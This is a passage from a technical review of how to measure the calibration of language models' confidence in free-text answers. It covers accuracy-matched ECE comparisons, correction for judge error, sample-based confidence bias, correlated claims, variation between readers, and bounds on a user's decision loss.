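| Comparison | Accuracy of A and B | ECE of A | ECE of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 80% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
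| Shared outcomes | 75% and 75% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Reweighting | 60% and 60% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Yang and colleagues applied this to eight pairs of open model configurations. Each pair was either a small and a large model or one model with more and less reasoning. They used five datasets and three kinds of confidence: stated confidence, P(True) and agreement between samples. In 265 of 720 comparisons, controlling for accuracy changed which configuration looked better calibrated. Of those reversals, 122 persisted in at least 95% of resamples of the questions.

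On TriviaQA, the stated confidence of Qwen2.5 72B had an ECE of 20.6%, compared with 32.8% for the 7B version. After reweighting, the 72B model's ECE rose to 40.0%, while the 7B model's was unchanged. On shared outcomes, their ECEs were almost equal, at 27.6% and 27.0%.

The problem also affects partial credit, which matters for free text. Yang and colleagues asked the same two models to predict what fraction of its tests a program would pass, or what fraction of a prompt's instructions their response would follow. The larger model had the lower ECE on both tasks, but the smaller one did better after reweighting and on shared outcomes.

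The original rankings may still be right despite these reversals, because the remedy can penalize a perfectly calibrated model. If A had always stated 0.8 and B 0.6, with the same accuracies as before, both would be perfectly calibrated. Reweighting A to 60% accuracy would give it an ECE of 0.20 and leave B at zero, while on shared outcomes A would be off by 0.05 and B by 0.15. A would therefore look worse after reweighting and B would look worse on shared outcomes, although neither has any calibration error.

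Ordinary ECE is still the right measure for deciding whether to take a model's "90%" at face value. In the original example, B's 90% is less trustworthy than A's. The matched comparisons help show whether the gap between the models comes from their confidence or from their success rates.

When methods rate the same answers, as in the long-form benchmark, accuracy is identical and can't explain differences in their scores. It also explains little of the difference in ECE between Band and colleagues' final model and their Factuality RL baseline, because the two answered nearly the same share of TriviaQA questions correctly. GPT-4 was about 16 points more accurate than the final model, which makes their similar ECEs harder to interpret.

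Changing the format can change accuracy and calibration together. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave nine models factual questions with and without plausible wrong options in the prompt. Adding the options reduced ECE by up to 90% and raised accuracy by up to 460% in relative terms. Some of the reduction in ECE may therefore come from the options making the questions easier, and it may not carry over to the same questions without options.

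### Which differences the tests support

When a long answer ends in something short and checkable, agreement between final answers is better calibrated than P(True) or stated confidence. This is the best-supported difference between the methods, but it supports pairwise self-consistency only indirectly, because that method measures the similarity of whole texts. The tests also give good reason not to multiply token probabilities over a long answer, or to rely on a chat model's stated confidence without checking it on questions of similar difficulty.

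These studies don't show which method would work best for the Curie paragraph. None of them tests Yukun Huang and colleagues' score distributions or Band and colleagues' reader forecasts. The published errors for those two methods aren't comparable, because ECE-M concerns the grade of a whole answer and the reader's ECE concerns the answer to one question. The models, datasets and judges also differed.

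A shared test could use ASQA's ambiguous questions. One model would write all the paragraphs, a judge would grade each one, and a reader would forecast the answer under every interpretation. Both methods could then inform the same decision, such as whether to keep a paragraph or pay for a stronger model's answer.

Even then, comparing the two methods would require converting one kind of output into the other. The score distribution directly gives the probability that a paragraph is good enough. The reader's forecasts give a probability for each interpretation, but not the probability that the paragraph handles all of them correctly, because the errors may be related. Rank-calibration would avoid the conversion, but it would compare how the two methods order the paragraphs, not how accurate their probabilities are.

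## How uncertainty about calibration error carries over to free text

The statistical tools for measuring calibration error on multiple choice also work on free text. Binning, debiasing and the confidence interval of Sun and colleagues need only a list of confidences and a record of which events happened. The event can be "option B is correct", "this claim is true" or "the reader's top answer is right". But a model's measured calibration error for one of these events is not an estimate of its error for another, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

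Band and colleagues' final model had an ECE of 0.108 (95% interval 0.101 to 0.117) for a simulated reader's answers to trivia questions and 0.266 (0.253 to 0.280) for the claims in its biographies. The subject matter changed along with the event, but a developer who relied on the first interval alone would have badly underestimated the second error.

Even when researchers measure the right event, free text adds errors that the usual interval leaves out.

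| Multiple choice | Free text | Methods most affected |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key is exact | A judge makes mistakes | All that use a model as judge |
| The option probabilities are exact | Confidence may come from a few samples | Degrees of correctness, semantic classes, claims scored by agreement |
| Each question gives one event | Claims from one text share mistakes | Atomic claims |
| Nobody has to interpret the confidence | Readers interpret the same words differently | Reader forecasts |

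Published work on judge error mainly addresses overall accuracy, not calibration. The worked figures for the other three come from applying standard statistical formulas to assumed numbers, not from the papers on these methods.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Lee, Zeng and colleagues describe a judge with two numbers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). The sensitivity q₁ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the specificity q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a share θ of the answers is right, the judge accepts on average

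q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Suppose a judge grades 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly, and a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.95. The judge accepts 855 of the 950 right answers and 5 of the 50 wrong ones. The measured accuracy is 0.86, so the model looks overconfident by 9 percentage points. At a confidence of 0.05, the judge accepts 14% of the answers, so the same model looks underconfident. If the model's confidences were spread evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE would be 0.05, and a larger test set would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true value of zero.

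A judge's mistakes can also hide miscalibration. For example, a lenient judge might accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model gives answers a confidence of 0.6 and only half of them are right, this judge accepts 60% of them (0.45 + 0.15), so the calibration looks perfect.

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for medical screening tests:

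θ = (accepted share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the first example, (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95, the true accuracy.

Lee and colleagues correct a single overall accuracy. To correct a calibration error, researchers need to apply the formula to the accuracy in each bin before comparing it with the confidence. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same at every confidence, which may not hold. A judge might accept false claims more readily when the text states them firmly. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, and researchers could do the same for high and low confidences. The correction also magnifies sampling noise, because it divides by 0.8. Debiasing therefore has to subtract the sampling variance of the judge's accepted share divided by 0.8², or 0.64.

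### How uncertainty about the judge widens the interval

Nobody knows a judge's error rates exactly. Researchers estimate them from answers that people have also labelled, m₁ of them right and m₀ wrong. With n test answers and an accepted share p, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

The first term reflects the choice of test questions, and the other two reflect uncertainty about the judge. For a bin of 200 answers with a true accuracy of 0.95, and a judge whose two error rates are both 10%, the formula gives these 95% margins:

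| Judge | Test answers in the bin | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 | ±0.03 |
| Error rates known exactly | 200 | ±0.06 |
| Error rates estimated from 100 right and 100 wrong answers | 200 | ±0.09 |
| Error rates estimated from 100 right and 100 wrong answers | Unlimited | ±0.07 |

More test questions can't bring the margin below 0.07, since the rest of the uncertainty is about the judge. (For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval slightly, and they cut it off at 0 and 1.)

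In their simulations with the lenient judge, 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, their 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval that treated the judge's verdicts as correct almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of mistake roughly cancelled. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots. The intervals covered the true rates at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. These are overall rates, and the accuracy in a single bin would usually be even less certain.

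All the bins rely on the same estimates of the judge's error rates, so a mistake in those estimates shifts the corrected accuracy in every bin. If the judge really accepts 87% of right answers and the researcher's estimate is 90%, the corrected accuracy at a confidence of 0.95 is 0.914 instead of 0.95, and it is too low in the neighbouring bins as well. An interval for the whole calibration error has to include this shared uncertainty, for example by resampling the labelled answers along with the test answers.

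### Where to spend the human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), an alternative correction, measures the average difference between the judge's and people's verdicts on the labelled answers and subtracts it from the share that the judge accepts in the test set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. But Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased if the share of right answers differs between the labelled answers and the test set.

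The bins of a reliability diagram differ in this way. Suppose half of the labelled answers are right. The judge with 90% accuracy will also accept about half of them, so the average difference between its verdicts and the labels is zero, and PPI leaves the measured 0.86 unchanged. To use PPI for calibration, researchers would need separate labels for each bin, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can pool labels across bins.

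The next table shows the standard error of the accuracy in a high bin and a middle bin, calculated with both papers' variance formulas. The calculation assumes ten bins, with 200 judged answers in each bin and 200 human labels in total. PPI++ is a version of PPI that also tunes the weight given to the judge.

| Method | Accuracy 0.95 | Accuracy 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only, 20 per bin | 0.049 | 0.111 |
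| PPI++, 20 labels per bin | 0.043 | 0.072 |
| Rogan–Gladen, all 200 labels pooled | 0.047 | 0.051 |

The judge cuts the standard error by more than half in the middle bin, but it adds little precision beyond what 20 human labels give in the high bin, where users are most likely to accept an answer without checking it.

Judge scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulated comparisons of systems, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that using raw judge scores produced too many false findings. For many measures of agreement between numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's software also does not apply PPI with fewer than 15 human labels. If each bin had to meet that minimum, a ten-bin diagram would need at least 150 labels.

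Researchers can also combine several judges. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, studied panels of judges that choose the better of two responses. Keeping the whole panel and calibrating its combined verdict on labelled data usually gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate judges. On one benchmark, the log loss was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with the best five. It is unclear whether this result holds for judges that check facts in long texts.

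Graded scores are harder to correct than binary ones because there are more error rates to estimate. With six grades, the correction uses the chance of each verdict for each true grade, which means 30 free numbers instead of two. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, a judge that favoured middle grades put 312 of 1,000 items in a grade where 250 belonged. The correction, based on 200 labelled items, reduced that count to about 265. But across the six grades, the corrected counts varied two to five times as much between runs as the uncorrected ones.

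Yukun Huang and colleagues had people grade 75 answers per task, which is too few to estimate 30 numbers well. GPT-4's scores differed from the human averages by 0.13 on average for ASQA and 0.09 for ELI5, on a scale with steps of 0.2. ECE-M depends on the exact grade, so differences of this size could affect it considerably. Correcting for them might raise or lower the published calibration errors.

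### Confidences estimated from a few samples

A confidence based on agreement between samples is only an estimate of a probability. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, its true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a researcher estimates each answer's probability as the share of ten samples that give that answer. Answers given by all ten samples will be right only about 92% of the time.

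The reason is that some answers reach 10 out of 10 by luck. One with a true probability of 0.8 does so about 11% of the time, and no answer has a true probability above 1 to balance it. If k of N samples agree, the average true probability is

(k + 1) / (N + 2),

a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession.

| Samples that agree, out of 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
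| Share of answers that are right | 8% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 92% |

The resulting ECE is 1/(2(N + 1)) when N is even, which is 0.045 for ten samples and 0.010 for fifty. It does not depend on the number of questions in the test. It is separate from the winner's curse, which arises only when someone picks the most common answer.

This error counts as miscalibration if users will receive confidences based on ten samples, because they will see "100%" on answers that are right 92% of the time. A study of the model's own distribution of answers should instead treat it as measurement noise. Replacing k/10 with (k + 1)/12 removes the error if the true probabilities are evenly spread. If most of them are close to 0 or 1, the original error is smaller and this adjustment would overcorrect, so recalibrating on labelled data is safer.

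The problem affects both of Yukun Huang and colleagues' methods because they rely on only ten gradings or nine comparisons. Having six possible scores can make it worse. If every way of dividing the probability among six scores is equally likely, the formula becomes (k + 1)/(N + 6). A score that receives all ten gradings would then be correct only 11/16, or 69%, of the time. This noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE-M of about 0.054. Real models probably concentrate their probability on one or two scores, which reduces the effect.

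### Rare scores make ECE-M noisier

ECE-M also has the usual bias from a limited number of answers. If all distributions over the six scores are again equally likely, but the confidences are exact, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE-M of about 0.03 by chance with ten bins and 500 answers, the size of Huang and colleagues' question-answering tests. It would be about 0.07 with 100 answers, which matches the number of articles they had each model summarize.

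Rare scores are the hardest to assess. Under the same assumption, only about one answer in 500 would have a confidence above 0.7 in any given score, so the test would provide little evidence of whether such high confidences are justified. The weights in ECE-M are also estimates. If 25 of 500 answers receive a score, its weight is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01, a fifth of the weight. This uncertainty has little effect on ECE-M when all the scores have similar calibration errors, but it matters more when a rare score has a much larger error than the others.

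The calibration tables in Huang and colleagues' paper don't include intervals. Resampling whole questions and recalculating both the weights and the errors each time would give a useful interval. It still wouldn't account for GPT-4's systematic mistakes as a judge, which repeated grading by the same model doesn't remove.

### Claims from the same text

To see how much information is lost when claims share mistakes, suppose there are 500 biographies with 20 claims each, and the residuals (1 for a right claim or 0 for a wrong one, minus its confidence) of any two claims from the same biography have a correlation of 0.2. Survey statisticians divide the number of observations by the design effect, which is

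1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8.

The 10,000 claims therefore estimate average overconfidence about as precisely as 2,080 independent claims would, and the interval is about 2.2 times as wide as it would be if all 10,000 were independent.

Lengthening each biography adds little to the effective number of claims. With 40 claims in each biography, the total doubles to 20,000, but the effective number rises only to about 2,270. With 500 biographies, it can never exceed 500/0.2, or 2,500, however long they are. Doubling the number of biographies doubles the effective number.

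The effect on ECE depends on which confidence bins a text's claims fall into. If all 20 claims share a bin, a calibrated model's ECE from chance alone is about 0.022, compared with 0.010 for independent claims. If each text has two claims in each of ten bins, the ECE from chance is only about 0.011, because few claims in the same bin come from the same text. But errors in different bins then tend to go in the same direction, so a calibrated model can look overconfident across the whole diagram.

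A common remedy is to resample whole texts. Researchers draw 500 biographies with replacement, keep all the claims in each, recompute the calibration error and repeat. This preserves the dependence within texts, but it has limits:

- The bootstrap still pushes small calibration errors upward, as it does in multiple choice.
- It needs enough texts. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals in evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and 2,000 claims from 50 biographies are 50 items for this purpose.
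- It treats the texts as independent of one another. Biographies of ten members of one family might repeat the same mistake.

Debiasing needs a similar change. The estimator that Sun and colleagues use leaves out the product of each residual with itself. For claims, it should also leave out the products of residuals from two claims in the same text, since these are positive on average even for a calibrated model.

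Band and colleagues report bootstrap intervals for their biographies, and the widths hint at how they treated the claims. Their final model's accuracy was 46.8%, with an interval of 45.5 to 48.1%. About 5,750 independent claims would give an interval that wide. That is 11 to 12 claims per biography, a plausible number for a paragraph. With the example's correlation of 0.2, 500 biographies could never be equivalent to that many independent claims, however many claims each contained. So either the claims were much less dependent than in the example, or the interval was calculated as if they were independent.

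If there were 11.5 claims per biography and the correlation between claims in the same biography was 0.2, the confidence intervals would have to be about 1.8 times as wide. Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE on biographies from 0.301 to 0.266. That improvement is about 3.9 standard errors with the published intervals and about 2.2 with the wider ones, so it would probably still be statistically significant.

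The same problem arises whenever a calibration plot counts several samples from one question separately, as in the long-form benchmark with 685,000 answers. It doesn't arise when each text counts once, as in Huang and colleagues' grades and the usual conformal guarantee.

### Different readers, different errors

The reader ECE depends on both the model and the reader. If a model writes "probably" next to answers that are right 70% of the time, five people who interpret the word differently can get different reader ECEs for the same model.

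| Reader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What "probably" means to them | 55% | 65% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Overconfidence, in points | −15 | −5 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The readers' average interpretation is 72%, only 2 points too high, but their individual interpretations are off by 10 points on average. A study that averages the forecasts before computing the ECE would therefore miss most of this error.

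Five readers are also too few to show much about other readers. The standard deviation of their overconfidence is 13.5 points, so a 95% interval for the average reader's overconfidence runs from about −15 to +19 points. Giving the same five people more texts wouldn't narrow that interval.

The human test by Band and colleagues had 1,008 questions but only about ten readers. Its interval for accuracy is almost exactly as wide as 1,008 independent questions would make it, so the published intervals probably don't include variation between readers. If readers' average errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, sampling ten readers would widen the margin of error on the ECE from about 0.027 to 0.041. Researchers could estimate the variation between readers by having several people read the same texts and then resampling both people and texts.

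Their other question-answering intervals apply to a single simulated reader, Claude with one set of instructions, and don't cover how the results might change with a different model or prompt.

Their intervals also don't all measure the same kind of uncertainty. For TriviaQA, Jeopardy and SciQ, the intervals come from a bootstrap. For BioASQ, Band and colleagues repeated the evaluation ten times with different random seeds and calculated an interval from the ten results, which covers randomness in the outputs but not in the choice of questions. The final model's accuracy on BioASQ has a margin of only 0.5 percentage points, whereas sampling 1,515 independent questions would give a margin of about 2.5 points. The ECE interval for BioASQ, 0.335 to 0.350, is presumably too narrow for the same reason.

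GPT-4 with example summaries had an ECE of 0.119 on TriviaQA. Its interval was wide, from 0.104 to 0.148, because Band and colleagues tested it on only 1,000 questions. This interval overlaps the one for their own model, so we can't tell from these data which model was better calibrated. GPT-4's interval also extends about twice as far above the estimate as below it, as expected, because the bootstrap pushes ECE estimates upward.

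### What a calibration error can cost a user

For any decision with bounded payoffs, ECE limits how much users can lose by trusting miscalibrated confidences. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this result to Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), but describes the limit as loose and points to a tighter measure by Hu and Wu (2024).

For a binary event, the limit can be derived as follows. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1, and the user trusts a confidence p when the true frequency is a. Replacing p with a changes the expected payoff of any action by at most |p − a|. The action that looked best at p can therefore be worse than expected by at most |p − a|, and an alternative can be better than expected by at most the same amount, so the user loses at most 2|p − a| compared with the best action. Averaged over all answers, the loss is at most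 twice the ECE.

For the earlier choice between answering and saying "I don't know", the limit on the extra loss is the ECE itself, because the loss from "I don't know" is always 0.3. Answering is worthwhile above a 70% chance of being right. Suppose a model's confidences are spread evenly and are all 0.05 too high. The user makes the wrong choice only when the confidence is between 0.70 and 0.75, which covers about 5% of answers. Each wrong choice adds 0.025 to the loss on average, so the extra loss averaged over all answers is 0.00125, a fortieth of the 0.05 limit.

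The limit is loose when calibration errors are far from the user's threshold, because those errors don't change the decision. But the loss can reach the limit. If the threshold is 0.70, every answer has a confidence just above that, and only 65% are right, the user answers every time and loses 0.05 per answer, which is the full ECE. Models that state only a few round numbers could come close to this for a user whose threshold is near one of those numbers.

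The limit also applies to the true calibration error, not to a measured one. Errors within a bin can cancel, so a low binned ECE doesn't guarantee a low loss. A cautious user would take the upper end of an interval for the true error that includes uncertainty about the judge and, for hedged text, about the readers. The limit covers only what the user could gain by interpreting the same confidences correctly. Hullman and colleagues point out that someone with better private information can do worse by following even perfectly calibrated probabilities.

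The decision must also be about the event whose calibration the researchers measured. A claim-level ECE of 0.05 limits the average loss from deciding whether to keep each claim, but not the loss from deciding whether to publish a biography that is acceptable only if all 20 of its claims are right, because the chance that all 20 are right depends on how often errors occur together.
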